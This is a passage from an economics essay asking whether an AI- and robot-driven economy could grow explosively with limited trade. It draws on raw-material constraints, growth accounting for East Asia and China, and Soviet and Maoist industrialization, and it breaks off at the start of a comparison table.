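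The evidence for a Chinese effect is weaker for oil. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (2024), which repeats a 2009 study by Lutz Kilian, divides changes in the oil price among three causes: oil production, general demand for commodities, and demand specific to oil, including precautionary buying for fear of a shortage. It attributes the fluctuations mainly to this last cause, whereas Chinese industrial growth would show up mostly in general demand. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, most commentators also put the fall in oil prices after mid-2014 down to supply.

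### Whether high prices slowed China

China's economy grew by about 10% a year between 2003 and 2011, according to official figures, as fast as ever, even though materials were expensive. If high prices were going to slow catch-up growth anywhere, they should have done so there. Growth slowed to about 7% by 2015, after materials had become cheaper. The slowdown helped cause the fall in prices, so the timing gives no sign that high prices held China back.

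A rough calculation suggests that higher raw material prices slowed China's growth too little to stand out in Chinese statistics. In 2010 China used about 9 million barrels of oil a day and produced about 4 million, so it imported 5 million. Oil cost about $50 a barrel more than in 2000, which added some $90 billion to China's yearly import bill, or 1.5% of its output. If higher prices for ores, metals and other materials added the same amount, the total loss by the end of the decade was 3% of income, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

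China could pay for the materials because its exports were growing, and it could get them because other countries hardly increased their use. According to Morningstar, copper use since 1990 grew 13.8% a year in China and 0.4% a year in the rest of the world. If the whole world had tried to expand at China's rate, mines would have had to supply all of the increase.

A closed economy, however, loses less from higher raw material prices than an importing country does. When China paid more for Chilean copper, most of the extra money went abroad. Within the world as a whole, a higher price only moves money from copper users to mine owners. The world is poorer only to the extent that producing the copper takes more machines and energy than before.

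### Poorer ores in a larger economy

Binder estimates those extra machines in an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He bases the estimate on ore grade, the percentage of metal in the rock. If the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and Binder assumes it needs twice the equipment.

Copper shows the effect best. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In Chile, the largest producer, it fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, during the boom, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in wires, pipes and machines, so doubling the world's stock of capital means mining roughly that much again. Companies mine the best deposits first, and Binder expects the average grade to fall to 0.37% as this copper is mined.

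| Metal | Capital per tonne mined if the economy doubles (today = 1) | At five times today's size | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth used in magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

None of this changes Binder's growth rate much. The economy can grow at 0.79 a year before he allows for more expensive mining, construction delays or consumption. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, the rate would fall to 0.77. The same increase for iron and precious-metal ores would lower it to 0.71. The increases he thinks realistic for all the metals together would lower the rate by about 0.02. Mining is only about 1% of output today, so it can become much more expensive without taking up much of the economy's output.

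The copper estimate is too optimistic at ten times today's size. By Binder's method, a tenfold stock would take about 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but he puts the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are also locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably stops holding at about this point.

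Manufacturers would have to replace much of the copper, and they can do so for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper.

Binder's multiples of today's economy also don't show how the mix of output would change. In his fastest-growing mix of industries, primary metals such as steel and copper make up 6.7% of output, against 0.6% now. Demand for metal would therefore grow faster than the economy during the transition, as it did in China. Metal use per person tends to flatten as a country grows rich and people spend more on services, which is one reason forecasters expected Chinese demand to slow. An economy that reinvests most of its output in machines would not shift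 towards services in this way, so its demand for metal might not level off.

### Oil and electricity

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and he estimates that about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Roughly a third of the oil burned to date, some 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that now exists. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport during the buildout. The remaining oil would cover that, though the later barrels would come from expensive sources such as oil sands. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than he estimates remain.

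This limit applies to oil as industry uses it today. Factories can make liquid fuel from coal, as South Africa has done since the 1950s, and the world has far more coal and gas than oil. Burning them on such a scale would severely damage the climate, so Binder also calculates growth for an economy that runs on electricity without fossil fuels.

| Energy supply | Binder's top growth rate per year | Time to double |
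|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

These rates leave out construction delays and consumption. Binder's main results include both, but they account for the change of energy supply only by doubling the capital that mines and fuel producers need, which lowers the rate to 0.70. His figures for nuclear and solar power are well below 0.70. If delays and consumption reduce the 0.45 for solar in the same proportions as in his main results, growth would be about 0.38 with delays and 0.21 with both. The last figure is about 23% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.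 Four hours of batteries would also not carry a solar grid through the night, so a reliable grid would cost more.

Binder later wrote that an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one at today's costs, which agrees with this arithmetic.

Better technology could greatly ease the limit. In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a solar power system for fast growth instead of long life, using thin plastic film that lies on the ground and lasts one year, with iron-air batteries for the night. He estimates that within about ten days it could produce as much energy as it took to build, even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Once the factories that make it and the delays in building them are included, energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale. Supplying 100 terawatts,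 a few doublings of the world's present power use, would also take more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. The design is best read as showing that an electrified economy could physically double faster than every two years, though the engineering is still to be done.

### The time it takes to open a mine

Ore grades determine what a much larger economy would eventually pay for its metals, but how soon it could get them depends on how fast companies can open mines. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that large mines that opened in the 2010s had taken about 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Planning and building the mine took roughly four of those years, and exploration, studies and permits took the rest.

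The time it takes to open a mine varies a good deal. Geologists found Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, in 1981, and it began producing at the end of 1990. Fortescue, an Australian company founded in 2003, shipped its first iron ore in 2008. Fortescue was mining a well-explored region, and iron ore needs less processing than copper.

As with chip plants, long delays need not matter much once an economy is growing steadily. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, taking four years to build a mine has about the same effect as making it 3.3 times as expensive, which by his figures would lower the growth rate by less than 0.05. But this assumes that work on enough mines began four years earlier.

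Binder expects electricity supply to double in about four years. For copper to keep pace, mines would have to raise output by 19% a year. The world's use of base metals grew from 23 to 107 million tonnes between 1970 and 2019, or about 3% a year, and the rate for aluminium during the China boom was 6%. Output could grow faster than this, because the World Bank notes that new reserves and better technology have kept commodity production growing faster than population for a century, and AI might speed up exploration, design and construction. Most of the 16 years it takes to open a mine comes before construction, so faster permitting would help more than faster building. Running existing mines closer to capacity would help less, because American mines already run at about 85%.

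At first, a fast-growing sector could get its copper from other buyers, as China did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sector uses 5% of the world's copper, that mines expand by 5% a year, and that high prices lead everyone else to use 20% less over five years. The sector's supply then grows tenfold. If the same happens over the next five years, its supply only doubles, because the sector already uses two fifths of the world's copper and the other buyers have much less left to give up relative to its use.

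## Surplus labour and the accumulation of inputs

New mines and factories need workers as well as ore, and East Asian countries found nearly all of their workers at home. If catch-up growth came mainly from moving people out of farming, sending them to school and giving them more equipment, these countries may have produced most of it themselves, and a closed economy might be able to do the same. The growth was large. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculates that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

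### Lewis's model of surplus labour

The best-known account of growth from inside is *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, a 1954 article by the Saint Lucian economist Arthur Lewis. Lewis asked how a country that saves 4 or 5% of its income comes to save 12 to 15%. He answered that profits grow faster than other incomes as long as firms can hire more workers without raising wages.

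Lewis divided a poor economy into family farms and firms, such as factories, that use machines and hire workers for wages. The farms have more people than the land needs, so some can leave with little loss of output. To attract them, firms have to pay only somewhat more than a farmer gets. Firms reinvest part of their profits in more machines, hire more people at the same wage to run them, and make more profit.

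Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 workers and that its farms produce output worth 70,000 a year no matter how many workers leave for factories. Landlords take the food that those workers used to eat on the farms and sell it to them. A machine costs 500, never wears out, and lets one worker produce goods worth 200 a year. The worker is paid 100 of this, and the machine's owner keeps the rest as profit. Owners reinvest half their profits, and nobody else saves.

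| Year | Factory workers | Factory output | Total output | Share of output saved | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 130 | 25,900 | 95,900 | 7% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 336 | 67,300 | 137,300 | 12% | 4.9% |
| 25 | 542 | 108,300 | 178,300 | 15% | 6.1% |

Factory wages are still 100 in year 25. Saving has risen fivefold as a share of output because profits have grown from 6% of output to 30%. Nobody has become thriftier. The country can fund its investment without foreign loans, but it still needs someone to make the machines.

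Growth slows once factories have used up the surplus labour and have to compete for workers. If the wage rises from 100 to 150, the profit on each machine halves, and factories that reinvest half their profits grow by 5% a year instead of 10%. Wages can also rise earlier, for example if food becomes more expensive or if the remaining farmers keep the extra food. Lewis pointed out that firms could then recruit immigrants or invest in countries that still had surplus labour. The world as a whole could do neither, though roughly a quarter of its workers are still in farming.

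The model fits the movement of Korean workers well. Between 1966 and 1990, Korea's total employment grew by 2.8% a year, while employment outside farming grew by 5.4% and factory employment by 6.3%. It fits wages less well, since Korean wages were rising quickly by the late 1960s. Ryoshin Minami, a Japanese economist, dated the end of Japan's surplus labour to around 1960. Japan's economy still grew by about 10% a year for another decade, so something besides cheap farm labour must have sustained its growth.

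### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to separate the growth that comes from more labour and capital from the growth that comes from using them better. The formula is

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity.

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. They serve as weights because a competitive firm pays for a machine or a worker roughly what each adds to its output. Suppose capital's share is 0.4, capital grows by 12% a year and labour by 4%. Together they account for 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 percentage points of growth. If output grows by 9%, the other 1.8 points are growth in total factor productivity.

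Nobody measures productivity directly, so errors in the other figures end up in it. The weight given to capital matters a great deal for countries that accumulate capital quickly. Page estimated this weight at 0.18 across 87 countries but 0.40 in rich ones. If a country's capital per worker grows by 8% a year, using the higher weight instead of the lower one reduces its measured productivity growth by nearly two percentage points a year, other things being equal.

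### Young's estimates

Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, produced the most careful growth accounts of the four smaller East Asian economies, counting workers by sex, age and education. The table gives his estimates for 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong), with contributions calculated from his growth rates and shares.

| Economy | Growth of output per year | Points from capital | Points from labour | Points from productivity |
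|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5% | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, outside farming | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, outside farming | 9.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Productivity growth accounts for about a third of economic growth in Hong Kong, a fifth in Taiwan, 15% in Korea and none in Singapore. These economies' productivity growth rates are ordinary by post-war standards. For periods ending by 1980, Young cites comparable estimates of 2.0% a year for Brazil, 3.0% for France and 4.1% for Japan.

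Inputs also grew for reasons other than the move out of farming. Birth rates fell and more women took paid work, so the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27% to 51%. The share of Korean workers with at least some secondary schooling rose from 27% to 75%. Better education added about one percentage point a year to the growth of labour input in each of the four economies. Korea's investment rate kept rising, reaching nearly 40% of output by 1991.

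Earlier studies had estimated much higher productivity growth for Korea than Young did, and one put it at 4.1% a year for the whole economy between 1960 and 1973. Young traces much of the difference to farming. Land and farm stocks made up 68% of the capital in that study in 1959 and hardly grew, which hid how fast Korea was adding machines and factories. Young leaves farming out, which also changes how Lewis's migrants are counted. A farmer who takes a factory job adds to labour input in Young's figures, whereas in accounts for the whole economy the number of workers stays the same and the extra output counts as productivity.

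### Krugman's argument

The American economist Paul Krugman brought these findings to a wide audience in 1994 with *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which argued that growth from adding inputs has to slow down, as it had in the Soviet Union. Singapore had nearly doubled the share of its people in work and couldn't do so again. It already invested 40% of its output and could hardly raise that to 70%.

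His numerical example shows why more investment can't make up for this. Each worker in an imaginary country has equipment worth $10,000 and produces $10,000 a year. New equipment earns 40% a year, and the country invests 20% of its output. In the first year, this investment of $2,000 per worker raises output by $800, or 8%. By the time each worker has equipment worth $20,000, output per worker is only about $14,000, and new equipment might earn 25 to 30%. Growth has fallen to 5 or 6% and keeps falling, because the number of workers never changes.

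The argument is sound as a forecast of slower growth, and Singapore's growth did slow. But according to *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Yasuba, 2001), Krugman also thought these economies would be unable to catch up with the West and overtake it. Singapore's income per head has since reached the American level, so gains that happen only once can still raise a country's income a great deal.

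### Hsieh's check on Singapore

In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, Hsieh (2002) measured productivity from what workers and owners of capital earned. If the same inputs produce more, workers must earn more per hour or owners must earn more per unit of capital. Suppose labour's share of income is 0.6, real wages for a given kind of worker rise by 3% a year, and the return on capital falls by 1% a year. Productivity then grows by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4% a year.

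In theory, Young's and Hsieh's methods give the same answer. Their estimates of productivity growth are nearly the same for Korea and Hong Kong, but Hsieh's are higher by one percentage point a year for Taiwan and by more than two for Singapore. On Young's figures, Singapore's capital grew three percentage points a year faster than its output. If capital's share of income was steady, the return on capital should have halved in 24 years, but Hsieh found that it stayed about the same.

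Fernald and Neiman (2011) offer a convincing explanation. Singapore's government gave some firms, many of them foreign-owned, cheap finance and tax breaks. Hsieh's measures of the cost of capital reflect what other firms paid, so they leave out these subsidies, which were growing. Young's method counts all income that isn't wages as a return on capital, including monopoly profits, which were shrinking relative to the capital stock. Allowing for both, Fernald and Neiman find that Singapore's technology got slightly worse, much as Young had said.

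They also find that output in the favoured firms grew by nearly 10% a year with no improvement in technology. Singapore had courted foreign companies partly for their know-how, but this finding suggests that foreign investment does not always bring it.

Even by Hsieh's estimates, inputs account for most of the growth. Fernald and Neiman compared the two methods for roughly 1970 to 1990. Productivity in the four economies grew by an average of 1.4% a year by Young's method and 2.4% by Hsieh's, while output grew by 8.5% a year.

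### China and the capital that productivity attracts

Productivity looks much more important in China. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues publish growth accounts with their model, in which Chinese output per head grew by 7.68% a year from 1978 to 2023 and total factor productivity by 3.05%. They attribute 79.5% of the growth to productivity. By Young's method, the share calculated from the same figures would be only about 40%.

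As with Connolly and Yi's estimate for Korea, the difference comes from how the investment that better methods attract is counted. Young counts it as capital growth, while Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues credit productivity with capital growth up to the rate of output growth and count only the excess as capital's contribution.

| China, 1978–2023 | Young's method | Method of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues |
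|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Capital | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Share of people in work | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

Young's method is better for describing what grew, but the other method is better for asking what would have happened without the productivity gains, since firms would not have kept buying machines that earned less and less. The other method also gives productivity a larger role in Korea. On Young's own figures, productivity would account for about three fifths of the growth in output per worker outside farming, after adjusting for schooling.

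The returns on Chinese capital also support a large role for productivity. If China had started poor only because it lacked machines, the few it had should have been very profitable. Earlier economists who applied the standard growth model to such poor countries got returns of about 500% a year, far above anything in the data. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues get realistic returns by letting productivity start low and catch up. When they held investment at 44% of output, its level in 2009, the simulated economy grew faster than China did after that year, so high investment alone can't account for China's growth record.

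Their productivity figure still includes a lot that didn't come from foreign technology. It covers farming as well as industry, so the move to the cities raises it, and it doesn't adjust for workers' schooling, so the spread of secondary education raises it too. In a 2003 paper on China, Young removed these effects, corrected for inflation that firms had failed to report, and found that productivity growth outside farming was respectable but not outstanding.

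For Singapore, such choices can change the sign of estimated productivity growth. Young's data give −0.3% a year with his capital weight of 0.53, but about 1.5% with a weight of 0.4 and no adjustment for the quality of workers or machines.

### What a frontier economy would lose

In the model that Zilibotti uses, the advantage of having others to copy depends on how far behind a country is. Its productivity grows at the rate

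η ÷ *a* + (γ − 1),

where *a* is that productivity as a fraction of the frontier's, η measures how much it copies, and γ measures how well it builds on its own methods. If η is 0.02 and γ is 1, productivity grows by 10% a year in a country at a fifth of the frontier level and by 4% in one at half.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much growth each country would have lost without this advantage. It replaces each country's productivity growth with America's, which was about 1.4% a year from 1947 to 1973 and 0.7% from 1978 to 2023. The last column also removes the investment that the faster productivity growth would have attracted. It uses a labour share of 0.6 for Japan, Young's 0.68 for Korea and 0.5 for China.

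| Country | Actual growth per year | With American productivity growth | With less investment as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| South Korea, 1966–1990, outside farming | 10.4% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| China, 1978–2023, per head | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

Korea would have lost little of its growth, Japan up to half and China more than half. The true contrast is smaller, because the Chinese figure includes schooling and the move out of farming. Even so, generalizing from Korea and Singapore to the whole region would be a mistake.

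We also can't conclude from the Korean row that the outside world mattered little. Korea's capital grew by nearly 14% a year, and many of the machines were imported, but growth accounting doesn't separate these from machines made in Korea. Labour is the only input that Korea clearly supplied for itself, and it contributed 4.4 of the 10.4 percentage points of growth.

A rich economy couldn't repeat that contribution with human workers. Most of its adults already have jobs and secondary schooling, and few still work on farms. Without a new source of labour, a frontier economy would lack most of the growth in labour input that Korea had, as well as the gains from copying. The United Nations expects China's population to shrink by 1.7% a year in the long run. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that China would then need productivity growth of 4.7% a year to keep total income growing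 at 3%. They think advances in AI and automation make this conceivable, but find little support for it in the historical record.

### Robots as surplus labour

Robots that could do any worker's job would act like Lewis's surplus labour. Firms could add workers without bidding up wages, and the supply wouldn't run out as long as factories could make more robots. In the growth-accounting example, if robots let labour grow by 12% a year, as fast as capital, inputs contribute 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 12 = 12 percentage points of growth with no improvement in productivity. A frontier economy could therefore grow that fast without a more advanced economy to copy.

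However, someone has to pay to build a robot before it can work, whereas factories could hire farmers who already existed. If ordinary capital is worth two years' output and the robots are worth one year's, expanding both by 12% a year takes 36% of output, about the share Korea saved in 1986. Replacing worn-out capital and robots would take more.

How fast an economy can grow by adding robots depends on what they cost. In Krugman's example, growth slows because each worker gets more and more equipment. Suppose firms could instead spend $15,000 on a robot that replaced a worker and $10,000 on equipment for it to use. Each $25,000 spent this way would add $10,000 a year to output. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 8% a year, as long as prices stayed the same and nothing wore out. Growth would be 4% if the robot cost $40,000 and about 13% if it cost $5,000. Binder's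 central assumptions imply a cost of about $11,000 for the robot and computing needed to replace one manual worker, but no robot yet does as much work as he assumes.

Robots would also affect wages differently than Lewis's migrants did. Factories had to pay migrants at least as much as they could earn by staying on the farm. In any job that robots could do, employers would pay a person no more than it cost to use a robot, even if that was too little to live on. In jobs that robots couldn't do, wages would rise as the rest of the economy grew, much as they do in Lewis's model once the farms have no more workers to spare.

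## Soviet and Maoist industrialization with limited trade

The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao also had plenty of farm workers to move into factories, but traded far less than Korea or Japan. They are the largest examples of industrial growth with little help from world markets. Both began by buying foreign equipment and designs, so neither was a closed economy. Both governments also caused famines that killed millions, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of limited trade.

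### Soviet growth from 1928 to 1940

Official Soviet statistics put the growth of national income at about 14% a year between 1928 and 1940, but most modern estimates are closer to 5%. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that total output rose by 72% between 1928 and 1939, or 5.0% a year. Davies and Harrison estimate that real income per head rose by roughly 60% by 1940, while Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, estimate that output per head rose by 80%. Those figures imply growth per head of 4% and 5% a year, or about 5% and 6% in total once population growth is included. The Russian economist Girsh Khanin estimated that total output grew by only about 3% a year.

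Estimates of Soviet growth differ partly because they use prices from different years. In an invented example, a country goes from making 10 machines to 50 while its grain harvest stays at 100 sacks. If a machine is valued at ten sacks, its price at the start, output triples. If it is valued at two sacks, its price by the end, output rises by only 67%. The American economist Abram Bergson found that Soviet output grew by about 12% a year between 1928 and 1937 in 1928 prices, but by about 5% in 1937 prices. Any boom that makes machines much cheaper would cause the same problem, including one directed by AI.

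Physical quantities avoid the problem, though they miss changes in quality. In the table, the Soviet figures for electricity and machine tools come from Cheremukhin and colleagues, and the rest are official statistics.

| Output | Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | China, 1952–1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 4.3 times (13% a year) | 24 times (13% a year) |
| Electricity | 9 times (20% a year) | 35 times (15% a year) |
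| Machine tools | 20 times (28% a year) | 13 times (10% a year) |

Soviet industry could grow this fast because investment rose from roughly an eighth of output to a quarter. Planners directed much of that investment to industries that made capital goods, as Feldman had recommended based on his growth model.

### Machines bought with grain

The first five-year plan (1928 to 1932) depended heavily on foreign machines. In a 1934 speech, translated into English as *Russia's Economic Growth*, Arkady Rozengolts, the commissar for foreign trade, said that the country imported 70,000 lathes during the plan and that Soviet factories made 38% of those it installed. "Lathes" here probably means machine tools in general. If both figures refer to the same machines, Soviet factories supplied about 43,000 of some 113,000.

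Foreign firms also designed many of the factories. The firm of Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Ford's plants, planned more than 500 Soviet factories between 1929 and 1932 and trained Soviet engineers to design others. An American steelmaker made the frame for the Stalingrad tractor plant, and workers reassembled it on site. Another American firm modeled its plans for the Magnitogorsk steelworks on the mills at Gary, Indiana.

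The government paid for much of this with grain. *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*, a VoxEU article by Cheremukhin and his co-authors, describes taking food from the peasants as essential to the plan, because grain exports had to pay for industrial equipment. The state forced peasants into collective farms and paid them less than market prices. Peasants slaughtered their animals, harvests fell, and about 6 million people died in the famine that followed.

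Soviet grain exports reached about 5 million tonnes a year in 1930 and 1931. They fell to about 1.7 million tonnes a year in 1932 and 1933 but continued through the famine. A tonne of grain can feed four or five people at bare subsistence for a year, so the 1933 exports alone could have fed more than 7 million.

The policy worked badly even by its own goals. Farm exports were supposed to pay for imported machines, but farm output collapsed and left less to export. Khanin's *From realism to utopia* finds that the economy fell far short of every major target in the plan's first two years, and that Stalin's circle had enough information to know it.

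### After the imports stopped

The Soviet Union then cut its machine imports by about 90% in two years, from over 600 million roubles in 1931 to 270 million in 1932 and roughly 60 million in 1933 (Rozengol’ts 1934, *Russia’s Economic Growth*). Rozengol’ts credited Stalin with the cut, but as a commissar in 1934 he had to. Economists disagree about how far Stalin chose isolation. The Great Depression had lowered the price of grain much more than the price of machines, so the country could afford fewer machines.

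Soviet output grew faster after imports fell. Maddison estimates that it rose by 2.3% a year between 1928 and 1932, when imports were high, and by 9.4% a year between 1932 and 1937. This is the strongest historical support for the view that a closed economy could match East Asia's growth.

Soviet growth before 1937 is less encouraging on closer inspection. The economy was recovering from famine and bringing into use factories full of equipment imported a year or two earlier. Soviet engineers also kept copying foreign machines without buying them. From 1937 to 1940, when Stalin was purging managers and rearming, growth fell to 1.8% a year.

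Imported machine tools probably saved the Soviet Union several years. It installed 113,000 machine tools during the plan, 2.6 times the 43,000 it would have installed without imports. Its machine-tool output grew 28% a year, and at that rate closing the gap would have taken about four years. The true figure could be higher, because Soviet factories used imported tools to make their own, or lower, because the calculation ignores the tools they already had. A worldwide buildout of AI-directed industry would start with the world's existing machine tools, so its position would be closer to the Soviet Union's in 1933 than in 1928.

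### China with Soviet help and without it

During its first five-year plan, from 1953 to 1957, China relied on the Soviet Union for industrial technology, much as the Soviet Union had earlier relied on America. The plan centered on 156 industrial projects, including steelworks, power stations and machine factories, for which the Soviet Union supplied designs, equipment and training. China eventually built about 150 of them. The truck plant at Changchun was a copy of one in Moscow that an American firm had helped to redesign around 1930.

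The Soviet Union lent China roughly $1.4 billion during the 1950s, much of it for weapons. China had to repay the loans, and it exported food, minerals and textiles to pay for most of its imported industrial equipment. As in Korea, foreign lending mattered less to China's industrialization than access to foreign machines.

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize within a few years. Officials moved millions of peasants from the fields to steelmaking and construction, and put the rest into communes. Local leaders exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share based on the reported figures. It exported over 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, while people were starving. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million.

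After a political quarrel with China, the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists, about 1,400 in all, in the summer of 1960 and cancelled hundreds of contracts. By official figures, China's output fell by more than a quarter in 1961. The loss of Soviet help worsened the crisis, but the famine had begun before the specialists left.

China's economy grew about 6% a year from 1952 to 1978 according to official statistics, or 4.4% according to Maddison's revised figure. The official figures show growth of about 9% a year up to 1957, with Soviet help, and a little over 5% after that. The slower period includes both the Great Leap and the Cultural Revolution, so the slowdown doesn't measure the effect of isolation. China's isolation was also incomplete, since it bought some Japanese and European industrial plants in the 1960s and many more Western ones in the 1970s.

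### Allen's case for the investment strategy

Allen argues that the Soviet investment strategy worked and that the violence contributed almost nothing to its success. To show this, he built a model of the Soviet economy with about fifty equations, based on Feldman's model, and used it to simulate the years 1928 to 1939 under different policies.

One policy is the share of new capital goods that goes back into making capital goods, which rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. Another is how firms hire. A firm that has to make a profit stops hiring when another worker would bring in less than the wage. Soviet firms had output targets, and the state covered their losses, so they kept hiring as long as each extra worker raised output. The last is whether peasants sell their food on a market, as they did in the 1920s under the New Economic Policy, or live on collective farms.

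The table gives simulated output for 1939 in billions of 1937 roubles. Actual output was 201 in 1928 and 345 in 1939.

| Share of capital goods reinvested in making more | Markets for food, profit-seeking firms | Markets for food, output targets | Collective farms, output targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 241 | 285 | 270 |
| 12% | 253 | 304 | 294 |
| 17% | 269 | 324 | 322 |
| 23% | 290 | 348 | 365 |

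With profit-seeking firms and the investment pattern of the 1920s, the simulated economy grows by 1.7% a year. Using more capital goods to make capital goods raises this to 3.4%, and adding output targets raises it to 5.1%. Collective farms add only another half a percentage point.

Even that half a point is doubtful. The simulation closest to actual Soviet policy overshoots the true output of 1939 by 20 billion roubles, more than the 16 billion that collectivization appears to add. At lower rates of reinvestment, collectivization reduces output. On the other hand, the simulations with food markets assume that farm output would have grown steadily without collectivization, which makes the market alternative look better.

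Allen also concludes that exporting wheat and importing machinery "was not necessary for rapid growth". The simulations only weakly support this, because they vary where capital goods go but keep the imported machine tools and American factory designs that helped Soviet industry produce so many of those goods. His claim is more plausible for the years after 1932. Supporting it for the first plan would require a simulation in which Soviet engineers had to build the tractor plants without Kahn.

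### The case that Stalin's policies cost more than they gained

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, ask instead what would have happened if the Tsarist economy had continued on its pre-war course. They start from the gap between what a worker adds in a factory and what the same worker adds on a farm. If markets worked perfectly, workers would move until the two were equal. The size of the remaining gap measures how badly an economy allocates its workers, and they split it into three parts:

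total gap = consumption gap × production gap × wage gap.

The consumption gap shows whether prices reflect what people want, and under rationing they don't. The production gap shows how much more workers' output exceeds their wages in factories than on farms, and a large gap suggests monopoly. The wage gap shows how much more factories pay than farms do.

Suppose a factory worker adds 6 roubles a day to output and earns 2, while a farm worker adds 1 and earns 1. The production gap, which is the factory's ratio of output to wages divided by the farm's, is 3. The wage gap, which is the factory wage divided by the farm wage, is 2. If there is no rationing, the total gap is the product of the two, 6, and moving one worker from the farm to the factory adds 5 roubles a day to output.

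For Tsarist Russia, Cheremukhin and colleagues find a total gap equivalent to a 1,050% tax, or a factor of 11.5. City wages were about twice rural ones, which leaves a factor of nearly 6. They attribute most of it to the monopolies and cartels that dominated Russian industry and kept output low. Soviet targets forced factories to produce and hire more, so the gap shrank. But total factor productivity fell well below its earlier trend in farming and industry.

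They then project Tsarist productivity trends and gaps forward from 1913 and compare the result with what happened. In the Broadstreet interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev says the Soviet economy only slightly outperformed the projection. He adds that without the monopolies, Tsarist output per head in 1940 would have been about 50% higher than actual Soviet output per head.

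People also had to live through the years of low consumption. VoxEU estimates that Soviet citizens lost about 24% of consumption between 1928 and 1940. If the Second World War hadn't happened and productivity growth had returned to its old rate, later gains could have been worth about 16%. Even on those generous assumptions, people born in 1928 would have ended up 1% worse off over their lives.

### How far the two sides disagree

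Guriev mainly objects that Allen's model fixes important quantities by hand, such as how capital is divided between industries and how fast people move to the cities. In the newer model, these follow from people's choices and the gaps. That is an advantage, but the projection of Tsarist trends has its own weakness. Allen points out that much of Russia's growth before 1913 came from a rising world price for wheat, which later collapsed. Most other wheat exporters then stagnated or declined.

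The VoxEU column accepts that Russia would probably have traded less in the 1930s under any government. It attributes part of the move into industry to this isolation, since a country that can't import manufactured goods has to make them. This explains why more Russians worked in factories, but it gives no reason to expect higher output.

Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both find that the main Soviet contribution was to move labour and capital from farms to factories on a huge scale. Both also think the country would have done better to keep the New Economic Policy than to collectivize, and neither side's evidence suggests that rapid growth required a famine.

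It is uncertain how much moving workers from farming into industry contributed to Soviet growth. Guriev calculates that if farming had 87% of the workers and 48% of output, moving a fifth of the workforce into industry would raise output by 69%, assuming constant productivity in each sector. But slides by Cheremukhin and colleagues put farming's share of workers in 1928 at 74%. Using that figure and the same share of output, the gain would be 27%.

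China seems to have followed a similar pattern. *The Political Development Cycle* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to the years from 1953 to 1978, when policy swung between a left that put industry first and a right that favoured farming and food. According to *Discussion of "The Economy of People's Republic of China from 1953"* (Bai, 2017), campaigns such as the Great Leap lowered productivity but narrowed the gap between agriculture and industry. The policy swings and the poor execution of both sides' policies left Chinese households much worse off.

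### Isolated and trading growth rates

| Country | Years | Yearly growth of total output | Time to double |
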